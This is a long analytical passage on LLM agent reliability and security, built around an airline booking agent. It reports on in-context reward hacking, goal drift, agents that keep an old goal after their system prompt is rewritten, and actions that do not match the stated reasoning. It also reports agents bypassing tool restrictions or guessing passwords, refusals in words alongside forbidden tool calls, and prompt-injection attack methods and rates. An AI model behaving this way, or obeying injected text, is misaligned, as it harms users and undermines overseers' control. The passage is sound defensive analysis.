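Data from the research organisation METR can test the compounding model more directly. METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and related fields, and records how long each task takes a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes in 80% of them.

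In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) observed that if an agent's failure rate were constant, its success rate would decline exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay. The 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life, and the 80% horizon would always be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considers within the margin of error.

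The prediction is much less accurate for a later model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. So the agent failed more often on fairly short tasks than a constant rate would suggest, and less often on long ones.

A constant failure rate could still produce these numbers if some tasks were easy and others hard. If the half-life were 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 29 minutes on the other 40%, with a constant rate within each group, the agent would succeed on 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, just as METR estimated. Ord anticipated this problem, noting that when tasks have different failure rates, the overall success rate declines more slowly than an exponential. METR also reads both horizons off a curve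 fitted to all the results, so the shape of that curve affects the ratio between them. A better test would use tasks of the same kind and difficulty per minute that differ only in length.

In METR's tests, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but theirs stayed above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, but he also says that combining results from people of different ability could create the same pattern.

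According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), METR attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to better reliability and error recovery. If METR is right, the formula pᴺ underestimates success on long tasks, increasingly so as models improve. This only partly helps with control, because recovery lets an agent finish more tasks but also adds unplanned detours that an operator who reviews only the final answer won't see.

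### When the agent's output becomes its input

A run can also go wrong without any step that a reviewer would call an error. Each output is added to the context, so the agent partly creates what it later reads. If it is scored on each attempt and tries again, the loop can raise the score without improving the work. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. It is "reward hacking" because the agent gets a high score while failing at what the score was supposed to measure, and "in-context" because this happens within a run, without changing the model's weights.

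*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated reward hacking with college application essays. One copy of GPT-3.5 edited an essay, and another scored it from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements. The two copies repeated this for five rounds on each of 23 essays, under four settings that varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see. Human annotators, three per essay, then scored the essays with the same rubric, without knowing their history.

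The judging copy's scores rose well above the human ones. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's scores stayed high. Another copy of the model, which scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, gave scores that stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the loop, not simply from using a model as a judge.

The shared history was especially important. The judge's scores clearly differed from the humans' when the editor and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. The gap became statistically insignificant when the editor and the judge saw different numbers of rounds, even though one of them had more information. The human and judge scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation, the most clear-cut part of the rubric. The effect was also weaker with GPT-4.

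These models are old and were tested on one subjective task, so the effect may not be the same size in current agents. But companies still build systems with the same structure. An airline might use a model to rate its booking agent's draft replies for customer satisfaction and return them for revision. If the rater and the agent share a model and a history, both could come to favour replies that promise more than the fare rules allow. A different model that assesses the case independently would be a better judge.

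### Goal drift over long runs

A similar mechanism can weaken the original instructions. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its system prompt as a run goes on. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm, where the system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of its portfolio companies. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal, but never a direct instruction to switch goals.

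The drift score measures how far the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal falls under this pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. Across four models from 2024, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic system prompt, which told the agent to ignore every other goal, removed most of the drift.

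But emphasis was not enough when the agent had to change course during the run. In another version, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary means and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no investments against its goal in 240 such runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of earlier history. In the hardest conditions, however, it sometimes failed to sell stocks it should have sold.

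Arike and colleagues also tested what causes the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt doesn't explain much of it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, the drift increased with the number of such replies. They conclude that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own past behaviour. The evidence from the random strings is only suggestive, because an agent that copies them can't trade and automatically gets the highest drift score. Most of the relevant correlations were also not statistically significant.

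Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All except GPT-4o mini, kept for comparison, showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. An agent that behaves well from a clean start may therefore behave differently when it inherits a bad history, for example because a company switched models mid-task.

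In one test of whether a running agent can be corrected, they rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to give the agent the opposite goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The version of Claude that writes out its reasoning first mostly switched. An operator therefore can't rely on a new instruction to change what the agent does, the way they could rely on an edit to the booking program's conditional.

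Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) cites earlier work in which drift settled at a stable level, and reports that in its own test under pressure, adherence to constraints levelled off after the second turn. But *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that violations tended to increase over time, particularly under pressure. The three models it tested abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy more readily than instructions that supported them. The two papers' findings may differ because their tasks were different. Menon and colleagues also got quite different results when they moved from stock trading to a simulated emergency room.

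An instruction can also disappear from the context. Harnesses such as Codex shorten the history when it gets too long, and *The Horizon Gap* warns that this can drop safety constraints. A summary that keeps only what is relevant to the current task may omit a rule that hasn't come up yet. The booking agent might handle 40 messages about luggage, lose the sentence about Basic fares in a summary, and then receive a request for a new flight. At least this problem is easy to fix, because the harness can reinsert the original instructions after every summary.

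### What the written reasoning reveals

The reasoning column in the booking agent's table looks like an explanation of each action. Yao and colleagues presented such reasoning as an advantage of ReAct because people could inspect it to understand the basis of the model's decisions. In a sample of correct answers that they checked by hand, 94% had correct reasoning and facts. This is good evidence that the written reasoning behind correct answers was usually accurate, but the model may have reached those answers in some other way.

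The model's written reasoning is part of the context, so it can affect every token after it, including the tool call. But the model computes the tool call from the entire context, and the written reasoning doesn't record those internal calculations. The sentence "The purchase is less than 24 hours old, so a change is allowed" may have led to the flight change, or the model might have changed the flight without it, simply because the customer asked.

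*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's results depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not on the alternation of reasoning and action or the specific content of the guidance in the prompt. The study tested earlier models that learned the format from examples, so it doesn't show that reasoning is irrelevant in models trained to use it. Menon and colleagues' results with Claude suggest that reasoning can matter a good deal.

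In some runs, an agent's actions also don't match its stated reasoning. Wang and colleagues recorded this mismatch in 43 of their 95 failed runs. In one case, an agent that was supposed to verify some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Several models tested by Menon and colleagues stated the correct goal but failed to sell the stocks that conflicted with it. But when Arike and colleagues asked agents for their goal at the end of a run, those that had drifted more also named the wrong goal more often. An operator should therefore take a worrying statement seriously, but a reassuring one doesn't guarantee that the agent will act accordingly.

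An engineer can test whether a sentence in the agent's reasoning affected its action by editing the sentence and running the step again. Yao and colleagues proposed editing thoughts in this way to correct an agent during a run. If the engineer changes "less than 24 hours old" to "more than 24 hours old" in step 2 and the agent no longer changes the flight, the sentence influenced the action. If the agent changes the flight anyway, the stated reason was not needed. Either result applies only to that context.

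## Tools: acting on outside systems and reading untrusted text

A mistake in an agent's reasoning does no harm until the agent acts on it through a tool call. Each tool result also adds text to the agent's context, and a stranger may have written that text.

### From a wrong sentence to a changed record

Suppose the booking agent wrongly concludes that a Basic fare allows changes after 30 hours and calls the flight-change tool. The tool changes the flight in the database, the old seat goes back on sale, and the customer's card may be charged.

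The harm a wrong call can do depends partly on how many actions the tool permits. Suppose the flight-change tool takes the booking reference from the customer's login and lets the model choose only the new flight. With 40 flights on offer, the tool permits 40 actions. If the model also supplies the reference and the airline holds 100,000 bookings, the tool permits four million. A command line, which runs whatever text the model writes as an operating-system command, permits far more. There are about 10¹⁹⁸ strings of 100 printable characters. Nearly all are meaningless, but the rest include commands that can read any file the account may open, change records, send data to another computer or install programs.

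It also matters whether the action is reversible, meaning that a later action can restore the earlier state with acceptable effort and expense.

| Tool | Actions it permits | Can the airline undo them? |
|---|---|---|
| Move the customer's own booking | 40 | Yes, until someone else buys the old seat |
| Move any booking | 4 million | Yes, with the same limit, once staff know which bookings changed |
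| Refund the customer's own booking | 1 | Only if the customer returns the money |
| Run any command | About 10¹⁹⁸ at 100 characters | Depends on the command and on backups |

A narrow tool's actions can be harder to undo than a general tool's. A refund tool can do only one thing, but money that has reached a customer's bank account is hard to recover. A command line inside a disposable copy of the system allows far more actions, but the operator can delete the copy and start again, provided it has no connection to anything outside.

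Tools that only read data, such as seven of the thirteen in Yao and colleagues' airline test, leave the database unchanged, but they can still expose private information such as a passenger list, and that can't be undone. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic warns that combining access to private data with the ability to act is especially dangerous. Harmless calls can also add up to a harmful sequence, so checking each tool separately doesn't show what the tools can do together. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, cite a study in which attacks built from such sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time.

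Few security studies focus on agents' actions themselves. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with what agents read, and only four (4.7%) dealt with weaknesses in actions, such as tool misuse. The review calls this out of line with real-world risk, but a count of papers can't establish that. The two categories overlap because studies of what agents read often measure harm by the tool call that follows.

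### What an agent can do and what it may do

An agent's capability is the set of actions that its tools and permissions make possible. Its authorisation is the set that the system's owner has approved for this user and this request. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the difference with a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has write access to the whole file system. A user outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to delete logs, even though nobody with the authority to approve the deletion has done so.

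A conventional update program could run for years under an account with permission to delete logs and never delete one, because none of its code does that. The account has more permissions than the program needs, but an attacker would have to find a flaw in the program to exploit them. If an agent runs under the same account, its model can output a call for any action that the tools and the account allow. Permissions are therefore the main limit on the agent, rather than a secondary safeguard as they are for the program.

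Tighter permissions block some unauthorised actions but not all, because authorisation often depends on facts that permissions don't record. For example, whether the booking agent may change a Basic fare depends on when the customer bought it, but the agent's database account has the same rights regardless. The Directorate warns in particular about systems that check permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can later exploit an outdated approval. It recommends starting with a limited set of actions and widening access in stages.

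An agent can also use a general tool to get around the limits of a narrow one. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that a near-final version of Claude Opus 5 had failed to open a web page with its restricted web tool and then fetched it from the command line, which its instructions forbade. An earlier version, accidentally logged out of a service during an evaluation, tried common passwords and eventually found another way in. Anthropic describes such incidents as rare, and neither involved an attacker. In both, the agent was technically able to do something it was not authorised to do.

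### Does a refusal in words predict what an agent will do?

Developers have mostly tested the safety of language models by checking what the models write, for example whether they refuse a harmful request. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether these results hold when a model has tools. They asked two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to transfer money in a simulated bank. A policy limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into several transfers.

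The test used 250 prompts, 50 in each of five categories: baseline requests, ambiguous requests (such as a transfer described as an internal adjustment), requests that needed arithmetic, requests that claimed special authority, and emergencies. Each model received each prompt three times, once without tools, once with a transfer tool that carried out forbidden transfers, and once with a transfer tool that blocked them. All 1,500 runs used a temperature of zero. The table shows how often the models attempted or completed a forbidden transfer when they had tools.

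| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 85% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Claims authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the policy. Mistral gave such advice in 2% of the authority cases, 18% of the arithmetic cases and 18% of the emergency cases, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that both models complied perfectly. In one example, when asked to move $2,000 as an internal correction, the model without tools refused and cited the limit, while the model with the permissive tool announced two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice.

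The model without tools couldn't transfer money at all, so its rate of forbidden transfers had to be 0%. The rise to 85% with tools is therefore little evidence of how tools affect a model's tendencies, though the paper concludes that access to tools causes the violations. Comparing Llama's text with its tool calls is more useful, because nobody could have predicted from its perfect record in text that it would attempt forbidden transfers in most baseline cases.

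Some details of the study are also hard to explain. For Llama's arithmetic cases, the attempt rate was 82% with the blocking tool, and the completion rate was 41% with the permissive one. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement, but the permissive tool didn't enforce anything, so something else must have stopped those transfers. In the $2,000 example, the model split the sum with the permissive tool but tried to send it whole with the blocking one. At temperature zero, the first tool call should have been the same in both cases, because the blocking tool hadn't blocked anything yet. Rounding differences on the server or an unreported difference in the context might explain this.

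Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and Mistral 7B from 2023, and a single banking task is a narrow test. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested the same two models and three others on requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. For harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, they measured how often the matching request with tools led to an unsafe call. The rate was 23% for Llama, 29% for Mistral, 52% for Qwen3-14B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B and 10% for Command R 7B. Bigger models did not do consistently better. Command R's low rate is weak evidence of safety, because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

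This comparison is better because each model is compared with itself, though the versions with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed too. Gupta and colleagues then looked inside the models for an explanation. They averaged each model's internal numbers over harmful and over harmless chat requests, and treated the difference as a signal associated with refusal. The signal was weaker when tools were present in four of the five models. When a run with an unsafe call was paired with a run without one, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. But when they restored the signal to its level in chat, most models still made most of their unsafe calls, and when an unsafe call did disappear, the model usually made no call at all. Refusing in words and declining to act seem to share only part of their mechanism.

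Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar gap in newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across 17,420 test cases, all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in the final message even though they had already made a forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times under a system prompt that told the model to verify authorisation before calling any tool. They planned 4,536 harmful runs with that prompt, so the rate is about 5% if the count covers all of them.

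The scoring may make some of these cases look worse than they are. In most of the six domains, any call to a tool that returned sensitive data counted as forbidden, and the scored message came after the last call. A model that opened a patient's record and then declined to pass it on would count as refusing in its message while taking the forbidden action. In some runs a gate blocked the call, and a model whose message began "I cannot" might have been reporting the block. Opening the record may itself break the law, but that is different from lying about having opened it.

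The size of the gap therefore varies widely with the model, the task and the scoring, and the figures of 63% and 85% should not be applied to current agents. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger, since one appears in every model that the two larger studies tested. An airline that wants to know whether its agent would change an expired Basic fare has to give it the tool and record the calls, because the agent's answer in chat may not match what it does.

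### Why a database can separate commands from data

Besides their users' requests, agents read web pages, emails, files and database fields. Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in this material as an instruction. For example, an airline's booking record might have a special requests field that anyone making a booking can fill in. When an LLM agent looks up the record, that text enters its context.

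Programmers know a similar problem from databases. In SQL injection (SQL is the usual language for database commands), a program pastes a visitor's input into a command, and part of the input then runs as a command of its own. The standard remedy is a parameterised query:

```
SELECT flight FROM bookings WHERE reference = ?
```

The program sends the command with a question mark where the booking reference belongs, and sends the customer's text separately. The database fixes the command's structure before adding the text, so it can only compare the text with stored references. If someone types a complete database command into the box, the database treats it as a booking reference and finds no match.

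In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C explains why this remedy doesn't carry over to language models. The remedy enforces a database's distinction between commands and data, but a language model has no such distinction to enforce, because "there is only ever 'next token'".

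An agent takes action a with probability π(a | s, u), where s is the developer's instructions and u is text from outside. A parameterised database query performs the same operation whatever u contains. In a language model, both s and u affect the scores for the next token, and nothing in the arithmetic prevents some u from making a particular tool call likely. The harness labels each item in the context with its source, but the labels are tokens too. A model can learn to treat text labelled "tool" differently, whereas a database keeps u separate from the query without any training.

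Complete separation would also make an agent useless. The database can treat a booking reference as inert because it never has to act on its meaning, but the booking agent has to read "no seats" and choose a different next step. The agent should respond to facts in the text and ignore commands, but ordinary language doesn't clearly separate the two. For example, a note that the customer has already agreed to fly on Sunday is phrased as a fact, but it can change the next tool call as much as a command would.

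David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, because models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. That doesn't rule out a good learned boundary, and experiments are needed to find out how good one can become. But learned behaviour doesn't come with the guarantee a parameterised query gives, that no input will be treated as an instruction.

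### The confused deputy

He suggests thinking of prompt injection as a case of the confused deputy, an older idea in computer security. A deputy is a program with more authority than the people it serves. It is confused when someone with little authority gets it to use its greater authority on their behalf. The attacker doesn't need to break into the protected system, because the deputy already has access.

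In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its payments, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to make the agent alter contracts and approve payments. The payment system receives valid requests from a trusted account, and the logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

If a conventional deputy such as a booking program changes any booking whose reference a customer submits, an engineer can fix it by adding a check that the booking belongs to that customer. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no comparable fix removes the risk from the model itself. Developers can only make an attack less likely or limit what it achieves. To limit it, he passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text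 from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A booking agent that reads a customer's email could then change only that customer's bookings, a restriction that code outside the model would have to enforce.

Attackers have started to use this route. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026) reports on a study by the security company Ox Security, which analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Among the suspicious servers that supply agents with tools through a common standard called MCP, 22% contained prompt injection or misleading tool descriptions, and 16% ran code during installation or loading. Among suspicious "skills", which are packages of instructions for agents, the figures were 26% and 0%, so a scanner that looks only for malicious code would find nothing wrong with those skills. These percentages cover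 only components that Ox Security had already flagged, so they don't indicate how common malicious tools are overall. The company also sells protection against such threats.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers have responded by training models to weight text by its source, an approach that researchers at OpenAI called an instruction hierarchy in 2024. As with the roles in Codex, the developer's instructions rank above the user's, and anything in a tool's output ranks below both. Some training examples contain conflicts between levels, in which the model should follow the higher one. Others contain harmless lower-level requests that the model should still carry out. Without these, the model might learn to ignore everything its tools return.

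Training a model on more prompt injection attacks doesn't necessarily make it more resistant to them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, with two automated tools, one of which found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. They then retrained a separate version of the model on each set and tested both versions with three unfamiliar attacks. The most effective of these hijacked 19 of 40 difficult tasks in the version trained on the larger set and 11 of 40 in the other.

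Forty tasks is a small test, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the pattern arose because an attack tool tends to reword tricks that work, so the larger collection contained more copies but not many more ideas. They then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against the resulting models less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

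Resisting attacks can also make an agent less useful. Retraining did not have this effect on Qwen3-4B, which completed 65% of ordinary tasks without an attack, compared with 62% before retraining. PromptGuard, which discards any document it flags as suspicious, blocked slightly more attacks in one comparison, but the agent completed the user's task only 16% of the time because it had lost the data it needed. An attacker who wants to stop an airline from answering its customers could therefore succeed even when the tool blocks the attack.

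### How often do attacks succeed?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test, a three-week competition organised with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and left no trace of it in the final reply, which is often all that a user reads. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

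Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call they needed to produce. Real attackers usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for single-message attacks. But the rates also average over many weak attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on another test by Gray Swan, which hosted the competition. That test used only very strong attacks, and Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 0.5% in the competition. Its failure rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

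The newest comparison, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, uses 1,130 attacks from a later round of competition, chosen because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 0.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. The chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and between 20.0% and 43.9% for the three versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic ran this comparison itself. It tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the others may have had some, which if anything would favour them.

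Testing against a fixed set of attacks is incomplete because real attackers change their approach when an attack fails. Dziemian and colleagues note that such adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences with a reported failure rate of zero. Anthropic therefore also tested its models against attackers that learn from earlier attempts. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models that write out their reasoning first, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

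| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The improvement within one generation is large. Only about one in 180 coding attempts succeeded against Opus 5, but by trying repeatedly, the attacker eventually hijacked the agent in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent 0.56% chance of success, we would expect at least one success in about 27 scenarios, so the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. An agent with a low average hijack rate can therefore still be easy to hijack in a few situations, and attackers have every reason to look for them.

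The threats and attackers in these tests differ from real ones. The attacker got hundreds of attempts at known scenarios, and an airline's monitoring might detect that many attempts. But the attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5, so an attacker trained directly against Opus 5 might do better.

Resistance to attacks in one setting is also a poor guide to resistance in another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts but 29.7% of browser attempts without safeguards. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that no coding attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts, but in a graphical interface the first attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

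The zero in the browser row is the basis for The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result depends on two safeguards outside the model. One inspects incoming tool results for text that looks like an instruction, and the other blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Without them, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

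### When is a low rate low enough?

These results are compatible with David C's argument that prompt injection can't be ruled out, because he doesn't deny that it can become rare. Whether rare is good enough is still in dispute, and the answer depends on the tools. He advises developers to assume that a successful attacker can do whatever they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

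Suppose attackers send the airline 10,000 emails, each with a 0.2% chance of success, the rate at which the attacks succeeded against Opus 5. About 20 would work. If the agent can only change the sender's own booking, a successful attacker gets at most a flight change that the fare rules forbid. The airline loses some revenue but can reverse the change. If the agent has a command line and an account that can read the whole database, one successful attack may be enough to copy every passenger's details, which the airline can't undo.

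## What testing can show about a system that varies from run to run

The attack results above are given as success rates because the same attack can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Results from ordinary tests of an agent can also vary from run to run. An airline that wants to know whether its booking agent keeps to the fare rule has to work out what it can conclude from a passed test, and how many passed tests it needs.

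### What one passed test establishes

Suppose an engineer asks the conventional booking program to change a Basic fare bought 25 hours ago, and the program rejects the request. The test shows that this version of the program will reject that request every time, as long as nothing else it reads changes. That test alone doesn't show what the program would do with a fare bought 26 hours ago, but the engineer can read the conditional and test it just below, at and just above the 24-hour limit.

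If the booking agent refuses the same request, the engineer has seen one sample from a distribution of possible responses. An agent that wrongly makes the change in 10% of runs passes a single test 90% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't eliminate this variation on a shared server, and even if the agent were deterministic, the test would only show how it answers that one email.

Failed tests are harder to interpret too. If a test of conventional code passed yesterday and fails today, something has usually changed, and the engineer can look for it. An agent can pass a test one day and fail it the next by chance, even if nothing has changed. Suppose an edit to the system prompt doubles the agent's failure rate from 5% to 10%. The engineer needs about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

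### Two agents with the same accuracy

An agent's accuracy is its average success rate. This average doesn't show how the failures are distributed, so researchers also use other measures. Let p be the probability that a run of a particular task succeeds, and assume that runs are independent.

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.
- pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, pᵏ.
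- Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². It is 1 if the runs always succeed or always fail, and 0 if they succeed half the time.

Pass^k and outcome consistency are both averages over all tasks. Yao and colleagues used pass^k in their airline and shop tests. Outcome consistency comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

A steady agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half, while an erratic agent succeeds half the time on every task.

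| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 50% | 96.9% |
| pass^5 | 50% | 3.1% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |

A programmer who can check every attempt before using it would prefer the erratic agent, because five attempts almost always include a good one. The airline can't discard attempts, since even the first one changes a customer's booking, so it would be better off with the steady agent. Once staff learn which requests fail, they can send those to a clerk.

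In practice, testers have to estimate p from a few runs, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. Five runs can't split evenly, so the erratic agent would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0. If the true consistency is c, the expected score from K runs is c + (1 − c)/K. A score of 0.60 from five runs therefore suggests a true value of about 0.50.

### The Princeton reliability study

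Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. The first consists of 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because the other 24 contained errors. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. The second benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

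The study's protocol calls for five runs of each task, at temperature zero where the provider allows it. GPT-4o also wrote five paraphrases of each instruction. In further runs, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or renamed the tools' parameters and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another language model then checked the runs for broken rules. On τ-bench, these rules covered unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and attempts to get around the policy.

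Their main conclusion is that reliability improved far less than accuracy over 24 months. The table compares two of the OpenAI models, with values from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Apart from the percentages, all scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
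|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.857 | 0.883 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Same sequence of actions | 0.754 | 0.815 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
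| No rule broken | 94.9% | 93.6% | 100% | 99% |

**Consistency.** GPT-5.5's accuracy on GAIA was almost twice GPT-5.2's, but its outcome consistency was only slightly higher. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can approach a task in more ways. Older summaries may give lower consistency figures because the original formula wrongly scored every task with mixed results as zero. *New Paper*, the announcement of the first preprint, gives a range of 30% to 75%. The corrected averages over both benchmarks range from 0.55 to 0.87 in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's dashboard.

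**Order of actions.** The study compares runs of the same task by how often each type of action occurs and by the sequence of actions. Agents scored higher on the first comparison, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". The sequence can matter a great deal. The Working Prototype's *Build for reliability*, a newsletter article, gives the example of an agent that sometimes charges a card before confirming the order and sometimes after. If a run fails between those two steps, the problem it leaves depends on which step came first.

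But part of this pattern comes from how the scores are calculated. The sequence score counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run into the other, divides by the length of the longer run, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the booking agent looks up a booking, searches, changes the flight and writes to the customer, then in a second run does the same but searches twice in a row. The order hasn't changed, yet the sequence score is 0.80, while the score for the mix of actions is about 0.98.

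The rephrasing score is an agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. GPT-5.2 lost about a quarter of its accuracy on GAIA when the wording changed, and GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth. Most agents coped better with broken tools than with new wording, the opposite of what one would expect from conventional software. The score may understate the problem, because an agent still gets a perfect score if paraphrasing makes some tasks fail and an equal number succeed.

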